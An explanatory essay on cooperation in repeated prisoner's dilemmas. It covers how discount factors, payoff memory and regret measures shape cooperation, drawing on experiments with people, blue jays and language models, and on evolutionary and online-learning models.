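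Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always. With the standard payoffs, the player's expected totals are:

- with grim trigger, half of 3/(1 − δ) plus half of δ/(1 − δ)
- with constant defection, half of 5 + δ/(1 − δ) plus half of 1/(1 − δ)

Grim trigger gives the higher total when δ is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a player who is sure that the partner uses it too. In letters, this stricter threshold is

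δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

Above this value, game theorists call grim trigger "risk dominant" over constant defection. The value depends on S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects, which does not affect the equilibrium threshold.

The formula helps explain the results above. In both of Dal Bó's games the stricter threshold is 2/3, so at δ = 1/2 even the second game failed to meet it. With Roth and Murnighan's payoffs the threshold is exactly 1/2, and at that value the choice is evenly balanced and the estimated cooperation rate stays near 50%. Meeting the stricter threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation rates are high only where cooperation is "very robust to strategic uncertainty".

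In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games with the same payoffs and continuation probability. As people gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels where it was not an equilibrium, but it did not reliably rise where it was one. The paper's 2007 working version presents this as evidence against the common assumption that people will cooperate as much as an equilibrium allows.

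### A partner whose strategy is known

If doubt about the partner holds cooperation back, removing the doubt should make people respond more strongly to the continuation probability, δ. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this by having 100 students play against a computer program that used grim trigger. The students knew its strategy, had passed a quiz on it, and could see its next move on the screen before choosing their own. Each played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, a student should cooperate throughout when δ is above 0.5 and defect throughout when it is below.

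First-round cooperation among students playing against the program rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues compared this with predictions, based on the survey's estimates, that cooperation between two human players would rise over the same range from 45.5% to 56% among beginners and from 16% to 63% after 25 games. The students therefore responded more strongly to the chance of another round than even practised human pairs do. Doubt about the partner may not explain the whole difference, because most people feel little sympathy for a computer, so the students also had less reason to be kind.

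Even with a known partner, the students did not follow the threshold closely. In a statistical model of all their choices, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased cooperation by 47 percentage points, although defecting is the best choice at both values. Raising it to 0.7, past the threshold, added only 22 points. Once a student defected, the program always defected for the rest of the game, but 52 of the 100 students still cooperated at least once after defecting. Only two students made the best choice every time.

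Many students also cooperated at first and then defected a few rounds later. This makes no sense if cooperating was right in the first round, because the chance of another round never changes. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these students were trying to guess the last round so that they could defect without being punished. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made fewer pointless attempts to cooperate after defecting, but they showed this pattern of late defection more strongly. A late defection in an experiment between two people may therefore be a failed attempt to defect in the last round, rather than a sign that the player ignores the future.

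### Blue jays and delayed food

In experiments like these, people collect their money at the end of the session. Defecting in an early round brings more points but doesn't get them money sooner, so their impatience hardly matters. The experiments measure how people respond to the chance of another round, but provide little evidence of how much they dislike waiting.

Delay matters more to an animal that eats each payoff as it arrives. Biologists have often failed to get stable cooperation from animals in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and one proposed reason is that animals discount delayed food very steeply. A bird that gives little weight to food even a short time away has little reason to accept a smaller payoff now, however many rounds remain.

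Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this explanation with captive blue jays. Each jay faced an opponent that either played tit-for-tat or always defected. In some treatments the jay could eat its food after every round. In others the food accumulated in view but out of reach, and the jay received several rounds' worth at once.

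When a jay receives its food should affect whether it cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each point in the standard payoffs is a piece of food, that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and that the jay receives its food after every fourth round. A jay that always cooperates then gets 12 pieces at a time, while one that has settled into constant defection gets 4. If the jay eats after every round instead, defecting always brings more food immediately than cooperating.

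The jays' cooperation was high and stable only when the food accumulated and the opponent played tit-for-tat. It declined in the other three combinations. Cooperating with an opponent who always defects loses food at any discount factor, so the jays did better by rarely cooperating with that opponent. Their low cooperation in that case also shows that accumulation did not simply make them cooperate with every opponent.

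Steep discounting can therefore prevent reciprocity even when the partner would reciprocate. But discounting may not be the only obstacle. Accumulation removes the advantage of getting food early, but it also lets the bird see the combined result of several choices, which may make the link between cooperation and food easier to learn. Because the experimenters controlled the opponent, the experiment also did not test whether two jays choosing freely would start to reciprocate.

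### Language models and the chance that the game ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the standard payoffs. Most tournaments began with two copies each of one OpenAI model, one Google model and ten hand-written strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every agent played every other. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and weak ones lost them. Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the game would end after each round, and was instructed to maximise its total score.

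Payne and Alloui-Cros set the chance of ending at 10%, 25% or 75%, which corresponds to δ = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. At the first two values, steady cooperation is the best reply to both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. At the third it is not. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
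| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

In a tournament where each round was likely to be the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly every time. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16.

The rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate could have happened without a change in its strategy. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, most matches last one round, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that opens by cooperating and only sometimes retaliates will therefore cooperate at a higher rate than in longer matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat the rise as the opposite of what a sensible player would do, but the results support the weaker conclusion that GPT-4o mini failed to adjust.

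This effect of the mix of moves can't explain Gemini's drop to 2%. The smaller changes are harder to interpret, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and a model's cooperation rate depends on its opponents. In another tournament with a 10% chance of ending, where most opponents were language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 92.5% of the time. That is about 7 points more than in the mixed tournament with the same chance of ending, a difference almost as large as the one between the 10% and 25% conditions in the table.

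The models also had to write a reason before each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 of these reasons and argue that reasoning about the horizon influenced the choices. A model can still misjudge the horizon when it mentions it. In one match against generous tit-for-tat, Gemini justified a defection by writing that a 25% chance of the game ending called for short-term points. At those odds, steady cooperation is still narrowly the best reply to that strategy with the 10% rate of forgiveness used in the tournament.

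Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In their prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. They paired the models in every combination, told each to maximise its own points, and obtained these average payoffs:

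| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Played once | 1.10 |
| Repeated, δ = 0.7 | 1.86 |
| Repeated, δ = 0.8 | 1.77 |
| Repeated, δ = 0.9 | 1.84 |

Repeating the game made a large difference, but changing the continuation probability, δ, made almost none. Tewolde and colleagues describe play in the repeated game as insensitive to δ and note that another 2026 study found the same.

The contrast with the one-shot game shows that the models responded to the presence of a future, but it doesn't show how precisely they weigh it. With these payoffs, the thresholds for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat are 1/2, and the stricter threshold for a player who doubts the partner is 2/3. All three values of δ are above these thresholds, so a player who calculated perfectly could also have behaved the same way at each. A test of whether these models respond to δ would need values below 1/2 as well.

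Two other results from the same study are harder to reconcile with careful calculation. In one version, the models changed partners every round but could see what a new partner had done before. Their average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9, although a longer future should give players more reason to protect their reputation. In a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund, grim trigger can again sustain cooperation once δ reaches 1/2, but at δ = 0.8 repetition moved the average payoff only about a third of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. As with people, the models often failed to cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

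### Language models told a discount factor

A prompt can also state a discount factor. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where nine copies of a language model played a donation game. In each encounter, one agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to give another agent 5. No pair met twice, so the recipient could not return the donation, but it could publish a message to everyone about the donor's behaviour. An agent that refused to give therefore risked getting nothing from later partners.

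Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game if γ is at least c/b, which is 1/5. Zhu and colleagues tried one value below that threshold and two above it:

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
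| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models changed their behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicts. DeepSeek's written reasons at γ = 0.1 compare the 1 unit a donor saves by defecting with the heavily discounted help it might lose later. GPT-4o mini always or almost always donated, whatever the discount factor. It had also failed to adjust to a short horizon in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, so its insensitivity to the future does not seem to depend on one game or prompt.

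Zhu and colleagues also compared games that the prompt described as endless with games of known length. They used a two-sided version of the game, in which both agents choose whether to give, and stopped every game after ten rounds. With public messages and γ = 0.99, o4-mini cooperated 5% of the time when told the length and 95% when told the game was endless. For DeepSeek's reasoning mode, the rates were 1% and 100%. Because all the games actually lasted ten rounds, the description of the future must have caused the difference. GPT-4o mini again changed much less, from 84% to 95%.

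The prompts in the main experiments gave the models information about the game's equilibria. When Zhu and colleagues removed this information at γ = 0.99, the strongest models still cooperated almost always. The researchers did not report the same check at γ = 0.1 or 0.5, so the models might have been less sensitive to the discount factor without that information.

### A stated discount factor and a trained one

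A discount factor in a prompt has a different effect from one used in training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to increase the reward it earns. The discount factor in the training objective sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards. If it is 0, an action that lowers the current reward gets no credit for benefits in later rounds, even if the prompt tells the model to be patient.

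The models' weights stayed fixed in the experiments above, so the points a model earned did not change it, and it had nothing to gain from them. The stated discount factor was part of the problem description, like the cost and benefit of giving. A model can use that number correctly without having long-run payoff as its own objective, just as an impatient person can work out what a patient investor should do. It may have learned how from text about game theory, or from training that rewarded correct answers to mathematical questions.

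A model can therefore look far-sighted in such an experiment even if its training was short-sighted in one respect. The usual training methods treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. A model trained this way may still calculate that giving is worthwhile at γ = 0.99, if calculating well earned it rewards for single responses. GPT-4o mini's generosity at γ = 0.1 is no evidence of patience, because a general habit of cooperating would produce the same result.

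The experiments with prompts show only whether a model can follow an instruction to care about the future to a given degree, which matters to anyone who uses one as a negotiator or trading agent. To learn how a discount factor used in training affects a model's play, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different discount factors and compare their play against the same opponents with the same prompt, which none of these three studies did. The studies also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and the models in the table above differ so much that it is risky to assume newer ones behave the same way.

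## Judging a strategy by its last result

Players can consider later rounds when choosing moves and still be short-sighted when choosing a strategy. In most evolutionary models of cooperation, players occasionally compare their payoffs with someone else's and copy strategies that seem to earn more. The outcome depends on which payoffs they compare.

Glynatsi and colleagues contrast populations that compare average payoffs with populations that compare only the payoffs from the last round.

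### Learning by imitation

In the model, N players meet in random pairs to play a repeated donation game, which continues after each round with probability δ. Each player has a reactive strategy, which depends only on the partner's previous move. Three numbers, (y, p, q), define it. The player opens the game by cooperating with probability y, and later cooperates with probability p if the partner has just cooperated and with probability q if the partner has just defected. Constant defection is (0, 0, 0), tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0) and generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1, q).

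From time to time, one randomly chosen player (the learner) may change strategy. With a small probability μ, the learner switches to a random strategy, which modellers call a mutation. Otherwise the learner picks another player as a role model and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_RM − π_L)))

where π_RM is the role model's payoff and π_L the learner's. The selection strength, β, determines how much payoff differences matter. At β = 0 the learner copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 1 the learner copies a role model who earned 1 more 73% of the time and one who earned 1 less 27% of the time. When β is very large, the learner nearly always adopts whichever strategy has the higher payoff. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) calls β a player's "payoff sensitivity" and treats it as a trait that can itself evolve.

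Models usually assume perfect payoff memory, where π_RM and π_L are expected payoffs, averaged over all rounds and all possible partners. With limited payoff memory, they are the payoffs that the two players received in the last round of their most recent games. One reason to consider this extreme case is that people who hear a list tend to remember the latest items best.

### Two limits on generosity

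Suppose everyone uses generous tit-for-tat except one player, who always defects. Glynatsi and colleagues call cooperation "stochastically stable" if the defector is more likely to copy a cooperator than a cooperator is to copy the defector. To keep the algebra simple, they assume a very large population, in which cooperators almost never meet the defector, and very strong selection, so that a learner always adopts the strategy with the higher payoff.

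Cooperators get b − c in every round. The defector gets b when the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. The partner always cooperates in the first round and forgives with probability q in each later one. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ in the average and the later rounds together have a weight of δ, so the defector's average payoff is

(1 − δ + δq) × b

If players compare averages, cooperation is stable when b − c is greater than this amount. That requires δ(1 − q)b > c, which means that the defector must lose more from the partners' retaliation than it saves by not cooperating. Solving for q gives

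q < 1 − c/(δb)

If players compare last payoffs, the calculation depends on what the partner did in the final round. With probability 1 − δ, the game ended after one round and the partner cooperated. Otherwise the partner cooperated in the final round with probability q. The defector's last payoff is therefore b with probability 1 − δ + δq, and 0 with probability δ(1 − q). A payoff of b is higher than the cooperators' b − c, and 0 is lower. Cooperation is stable if the defector's last payoff is 0 more than half the time, so that δ(1 − q) > 1/2, or

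q < 1 − 1/(2δ)

Under very strong selection, only the order of the payoffs matters, so the benefit b and cost c do not affect the limits for players who compare last payoffs. These players cannot sustain a generosity above 1/2, and they need δ to be above 1/2, which means games of more than two rounds on average. Players who compare average payoffs need δ to be above c/b, and the generosity they can sustain approaches 1 as the benefit grows and games become longer.

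With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit on generosity q is 0.63 for players who compare averages and 0.44 for players who compare last payoffs. At q = 0.5, between the two limits, a defector averages 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 per round, less than the cooperators' 2. But the defector's last payoff is 3 in 55% of cases, so a cooperator who compares last payoffs will usually conclude that defection is the better strategy.

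Judging by last results can also make the opposite mistake and protect a cooperative population that earns less than a defector. To sustain cooperation, δ(1 − q), the chance that the partner withholds the benefit from a defector in the final round, must be at least c/b if players compare averages and at least 1/2 if they compare last payoffs. Comparing last payoffs therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain only when b is more than 2c. With b = 1.5, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.4, a defector averages 0.69 and the cooperators 0.5, but the defector's last payoff is lower than theirs 54% of the time, which is above the 1/2 minimum.

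### An unbiased but noisy measure

These mistakes do not occur because the last payoff is too high or too low on average. If u₀ is the payoff in the first round, u₁ the payoff in the second, and so on, weighting each payoff by the chance that its round is the last gives an expected last payoff of

(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

This is exactly the normalised discounted payoff, with δ as the discount factor. In the example, the defector expects 3 in the first round and 1.5 in each later one, and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 again gives the average of 1.65. Experimenters can therefore pay participants for only the last round without making them short-sighted. Glynatsi and colleagues describe the last payoff as an unbiased estimator of a strategy's expected payoff, meaning its errors cancel out over many observations.

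A single payoff can be far from the average. The defector's last payoff is either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, while the two strategies' averages differ by only 0.35. A cooperator would need the defector's last payoffs from roughly 50 games to see, with 95% reliability, that their average is below 2.

Whether this noise changes the outcome depends on the selection strength. Applying the copying formula to the example gives the following chances that a cooperator who compares payoffs with the defector will switch to defection:

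| Selection strength β | Comparing averages | Comparing last payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 41.3% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 55.0% |

The chance that the defector copies the cooperator is 100% minus the figure shown, so defection has the advantage wherever the figure is above 50%. Under weak selection, the copying probability rises almost in proportion to the payoff difference, so the noise averages out over many comparisons. Under strong selection, a learner treats a lead of 1 almost the same as a lead of 2, so the strategy that wins more comparisons spreads even if it loses the others by larger margins. In this example, defection gains the advantage once β exceeds about 2.2.

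### Cooperation in evolving populations

The stability conditions apply to a population that already cooperates. To find out how often cooperation develops and how long it lasts, Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with c = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.999. Mutations were so rare that each new strategy either took over or died out before the next appeared. When players compared average payoffs, they cooperated 52% of the time at b = 3 and 98% at b = 10. When they compared last payoffs, the rates were 37% and 51%.

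All these populations moved back and forth between defection and cooperation, much as García and van Veelen expect. Players using something close to tit-for-tat displaced defectors. Generosity then drifted upwards by chance until it was high enough for defectors to invade again.

Payoff memory affected how long each part of the cycle lasted. At b = 10, it took an average of 159 new strategies to displace a population of defectors when players compared average payoffs, and 798 when they compared last payoffs. But populations using generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 were easier to displace when players compared last payoffs. A more generous version of tit-for-tat usually displaced them, so comparing last payoffs seems to speed up the drift that later lets defectors in.

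The copying formula helps explain why defectors are so hard to displace. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players live among 98 defectors at b = 10. Each meets the other in about one game in 99, earning 9 per round there and almost nothing elsewhere. Their average payoff of about 0.09 raises the chance that a defector copies one of them from 50% to 52.3%. If the defector sees only the last payoff, it sees a 9 in about one comparison in 99 and then copies almost with certainty. In all other comparisons the chance stays at 50%, so the overall chance is about 50.5%. A rare success, however large, cannot raise the chance of copying above 100%, so it has less influence than it would in an average.

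When players compared last payoffs, the cooperation rate also stayed near 50% for every benefit of 5 or more, while with perfect memory it kept rising as the benefit grew. Increasing β beyond weak selection raised cooperation when players compared averages but lowered it when they compared last payoffs. This fits the table above, in which stronger selection makes a correct comparison more decisive but also amplifies the noise in a single payoff.

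Of the three assumptions behind these results, the large population matters least. With 100 players, b = 3 and δ close to 1, the limit for players who compare averages is 0.658 instead of 0.667. Rare mutation is not essential either. When Glynatsi and colleagues raised the mutation rate at b = 10, comparing averages still produced more cooperation at almost every rate, and the difference disappeared only when nearly all changes of strategy were random.

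Strong selection matters more. At β = 1, the value used in the main simulations, the limit for last payoffs under the single-defector test is about 0.62 for b = 3 and 0.68 for b = 10, rather than 1/2. The simple formula is therefore only a rough guide at this selection strength, and the limit depends somewhat on the payoffs. Most of the cooperative strategies that evolved still had a generosity below 1/2.

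The difference between the two kinds of payoff memory persists when players can respond to their own last move as well as the partner's, and it also appears in other games. In the snowdrift game, both players receive b if at least one cooperates, and those who cooperate share the cost. Comparing averages allows more generosity in this game than in the donation game, up to 1 − c/(2δb). Comparing last payoffs still limits generosity to 1 − 1/(2δ), because the relevant payoffs have the same order in both games.

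### Remembering two or more payoffs

Glynatsi and colleagues then gave players slightly more information and obtained these cooperation rates:

| Payoffs compared | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last round of one game | 37% | 51% |
| Last round of each of two games | 50% | 86% |
| Last two rounds of one game | 49% | 85% |
| Last two rounds of each of two games | 50% | 91% |
| Average over one whole game | 51% | 96% |
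| Average over all rounds and partners | 52% | 98% |

Remembering a second payoff closes about three quarters of the gap between the lowest and highest cooperation rates at b = 10, and slightly more at b = 3. Whether the second payoff comes from the same partner or a different one makes little difference. Even with perfect memory, players at b = 3 cooperate only about half the time, so poor payoff memory accounts for only a small part of the defection there.

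Remembering a second payoff helps cooperation because the defector's average can then be b/2, as well as b or 0. If b is more than 2c, b/2 is less than the cooperators' b − c, so the defector comes out ahead only if both partners cooperated in the remembered rounds. In very long games this happens with probability q², so cooperation is stable when q² is below 1/2, or q below about 0.71. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, remembering the final payoffs of two games reduces the share of comparisons in which the defector looks better from 55% to 30%.

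If b is less than 2c, one success in two is enough to put the defector ahead, and the limit on generosity falls from 0.5 to 0.29. At b = 1.5c the limit with perfect memory is 0.33, so remembering a second payoff brings the limit closer to the correct value here too, although it allows less generosity. At b = 10 and c = 1, where the limit with perfect memory is 0.9, the same reasoning gives 0.71 for two payoffs and 0.79 for three. Players who remember a few payoffs still make mistakes near the boundary, but they avoid the worst errors.

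The model lets a learner copy a role model's strategy exactly, but real people see only each other's moves and have to infer the strategy from them. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that someone who remembers few payoffs may also remember too few moves to infer it well. Their results may therefore underestimate how much short memory reduces cooperation.

### Few partners and few rounds

The last payoff is a small sample because it comes from one partner and one round. Earlier research on one-shot games showed that sampling few partners can change which strategy succeeds. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) mentions an economic model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each player plays only one game before selection acts.

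*Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) gives an example from the Harmony game, where players have no conflict of interest. Two players who use the efficient strategy get 1 each. If only one uses it, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.75. If neither does, both get 0.01. The efficient strategy therefore gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

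In each step of the model, some number of random pairs play once. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The efficient strategy takes over when many pairs play in each step, but the inefficient one usually wins when very few do, unless almost everyone starts with the efficient strategy.

With only one pair per step, the payoffs between players with the same strategy have no effect, because their strategy is certain to reproduce whether they earned 1 each or 0.01. Only mixed pairs give one strategy an advantage, and in those the inefficient player earns three times as much as its partner. Selection then favours outscoring the partner over earning a high payoff. About ten pairs per step were enough to restore the usual result in this game, but a coordination game required about 100, in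 a population of 100.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) finds that sampling few partners need not harm cooperation in repeated games. In most of its simulations, each player's payoff comes from about two games. Populations of 1,000 or more still reach nearly full cooperation in the donation game, even when cooperating costs 95% of the benefit it provides. At that cost, the median payoff is 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Having each player choose 100 partners instead of 1 makes no noticeable difference.

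Mutations are frequent in this model, typically one in every hundred changes of strategy. In a large population they keep up a mixture of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift towards excessive generosity. Nowak also makes new strategies more likely to contain probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the process works much worse without this bias.

Nowak presents the results as holding where players have very limited payoff information. The information is limited to a few partners, but each payoff in the main model is an average over an endlessly repeated game, so it lacks the noise of a single round. The closest case in the table above is the average over one whole game, where Glynatsi and colleagues also found cooperation almost as high as with perfect memory. Both studies therefore found that one or two partners can be enough for cooperation when a player knows the average payoff over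 the whole game. Neither study tested whether a large population with frequent mutation would also sustain cooperation when players see only the last round.

### Discounting the past

A discount factor reduces the weight of future payoffs, while a short payoff memory reduces the weight of past ones. Glynatsi and colleagues describe their model as discounting the past instead of the future. Algorithms that learn from their own rewards, such as Q-learning, need settings for how heavily to weight both past and future payoffs.

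Brede (2013), in *Short Versus Long Term Benefits and the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied the weight of past payoffs continuously. Players sit on a grid and interact only with their four nearest neighbours. They have no conditional strategies, so each always cooperates or always defects until it copies a neighbour. When players compare results, they use a weighted average of up to 100 recorded payoffs:

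performance = (π₀ + wπ₁ + w²π₂ + …) / (1 + w + w² + …)

Here π₀ is the latest payoff, π₁ the one before it, and so on. (Brede writes δ for the weight w.) When w = 0, only the latest payoff counts; when w = 1, all recorded payoffs count equally; and when w > 1, older payoffs count more than recent ones.

Brede's stage game is a donation game with cost r and benefit 1 + r. When only the latest payoff counts, cooperators die out once r exceeds about 0.021, so they survive only if the benefit is at least 48 times the cost. At w = 0.99, they can survive at r = 0.8, where the benefit is 2.25 times the cost. With w slightly above 1, cooperators can dominate at every value of r that Brede tested.

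Memory helps here because it delays the learners' reactions, whereas in the model of Glynatsi and colleagues it helps by reducing noise. A defector who moves in next to a group of cooperators immediately earns more than they do. But the cooperators' records still contain the high payoffs they earned when they were surrounded only by cooperators, so for a while they appear more successful and the defector may copy them. Weights above 1 make the delay longer, which explains why cooperation does best when players give the most weight to outdated information.

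This advantage depends on everyone using the same weight. Brede also let players copy a neighbour's weight along with the neighbour's move. Cooperators then ended up with weights near 1, and defectors mostly with low ones. A defector who looks only at the latest payoff sees a high one and has no reason to switch. Cooperators do best with a plain average, because a weight above 1 can exaggerate an old episode in which defectors exploited them. When players copied weights too, cooperators could survive alongside defectors but could no longer take over the whole grid. At r = 0.2, about 60% of players cooperated, or 43% if players occasionally made errors when copying.

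When Brede reduced agents' payoffs for each unit of memory, defectors soon stopped remembering anything. Cooperators kept a limited memory, but once the reduction passed a certain size, they could not maintain enough of it to survive. *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game with the dynamic interaction between learners and profiteers* (2024) uses a similar fading memory but adds up the weighted payoffs without dividing by the total weight. A longer memory then also makes payoff differences larger, as stronger selection would, so the effect of memory itself is harder to isolate.

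Brede suggests that judging business leaders on long-term performance might encourage behaviour that benefits society. The model gives only weak support for this, because its players cannot reciprocate and judging them on long-term performance can also protect defectors. In simulations that began with a random mixture of players, defectors with long memories did well at first because their records included the high payoffs they had earned before most of the cooperators around them disappeared. Cooperators could displace them only after about 100 rounds, when those early payoffs had dropped out of the record.

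## Comparing with what others did or with what they would have done

An agent that takes every round's payoff into account can still misjudge its strategy by comparing it with the wrong alternative. Researchers who study learning algorithms usually measure performance by regret, the difference between what an agent could have earned by playing differently and what it did earn. What it could have earned depends on how the other players would have behaved, and the standard measure assumes they would have made the same moves.

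### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an agent plays n rounds. In round t it chooses action aₜ, the opponent chooses bₜ, and the agent receives the payoff u(aₜ, bₜ). The agent's external regret is

maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where Σ adds up all n rounds. The first sum is the total from playing a single action a in every round against the moves that the opponent actually made, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. Policy regret replaces those moves with bₜ(a), the moves the opponent would have made if the agent had played a from the start:

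maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The two comparisons give the same result if the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's. A weather forecaster can safely use external regret, because forecasts don't change the weather.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma that pays 1.0 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over 100 rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 60. External regret compares this with the 100 that constant defection would earn if the partner still cooperated every round. But a tit-for-tat partner would defect from the second round on, so constant defection would earn only 1.0 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8.

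| Agent's play | Earned | Best fixed action if the partner's moves stay the same | Best fixed action if the partner responds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 100 (defect) | 60 (cooperate) | 40 | 0 |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 20.8 (defect) | 60 (cooperate) | 0 | 39.2 |

Judged by external regret, the agent that earned 20.8 played perfectly and the agent that earned 60 played badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison requires a player to secretly make one sequence of moves while the opponent reacts to another, which they call "not a feasible situation".

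Liu and colleagues propose a broader version of policy regret, which also compares the agent with strategies that change their action during the game or respond to its history. The best such strategy against tit-for-tat cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, for a total payoff of 60.4. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of 0.4, however long the game lasts.

### Why low external regret leads to mutual defection

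An algorithm is "no-regret" if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round approaches zero. Several algorithms guarantee this against any opponent, including multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee forces the algorithm to defect in almost every round of a long game. If the partner cooperates, the algorithm earns 0.4 less by cooperating than it would have by defecting. If the partner defects, it earns 0.2 less. Its external regret is therefore at least 0.2 times the number of rounds in which it cooperated. For example, an algorithm that keeps its external regret below √n over n rounds can cooperate at most 500 times in 10,000 rounds (5%) and at most 5,000 times in a million (0.5%).

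Two no-regret algorithms that play each other end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 0.2 per round instead of 0.6, even though neither discounts the future and both aim for the highest total over the whole game. Even against a tit-for-tat partner, a no-regret algorithm has to give up the cooperation it could have had.

Arora and colleagues also note that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. The constant defector in the table has no regret partly because its defections led the partner to defect, and cooperating with a defecting partner would have earned nothing.

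### Giving the opponent time to respond

In 2003, before the term "policy regret" existed, de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* criticised the usual algorithms for choosing among "experts", which are strategies that each recommend an action. These algorithms compare all the experts against one fixed sequence of the opponent's moves, although different experts would have provoked different sequences. If one expert always recommends defecting, such an algorithm comes to follow it and never learns that a tit-for-tat partner cooperates only in response to cooperation.

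De Farias and Megiddo's alternative, the Strategic Experts Algorithm, works in phases and follows one expert throughout each phase. An expert's first phase lasts one round, its second lasts two, and so on. The algorithm judges each expert only by the payoffs earned while following that expert. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i and otherwise picks the one with the best average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, an expert that always cooperates earns close to 0.6 per round in a long phase and one that always defects earns close to 0.2, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

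Arora and colleagues used a similar idea to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret. The agent repeats each action for a block of rounds and gives the algorithm only the average payoff of the block. With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the total payoffs for a block are:

| Agent's action | Partner starts the block by cooperating | Partner starts the block by defecting |
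|---|---|---|
| Cooperate ten times | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Defect ten times | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Cooperation now yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does at the start of the block, so an ordinary no-regret algorithm that chooses one action per block will learn to cooperate. With these payoffs, blocks of three rounds are long enough.

The method works if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's last m actions, because then at most the first m rounds of each block depend on what the agent did before that block. Longer blocks make these rounds a smaller share of the total but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. With a standard algorithm whose external regret grows like √n, the best compromise is a block length of about n^(1/3), and policy regret then grows like n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, policy regret over a million rounds is 10,000, or 0.01 units of payoff per round,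 compared with 1,000, or 0.001 per round, for the standard algorithm's external regret.

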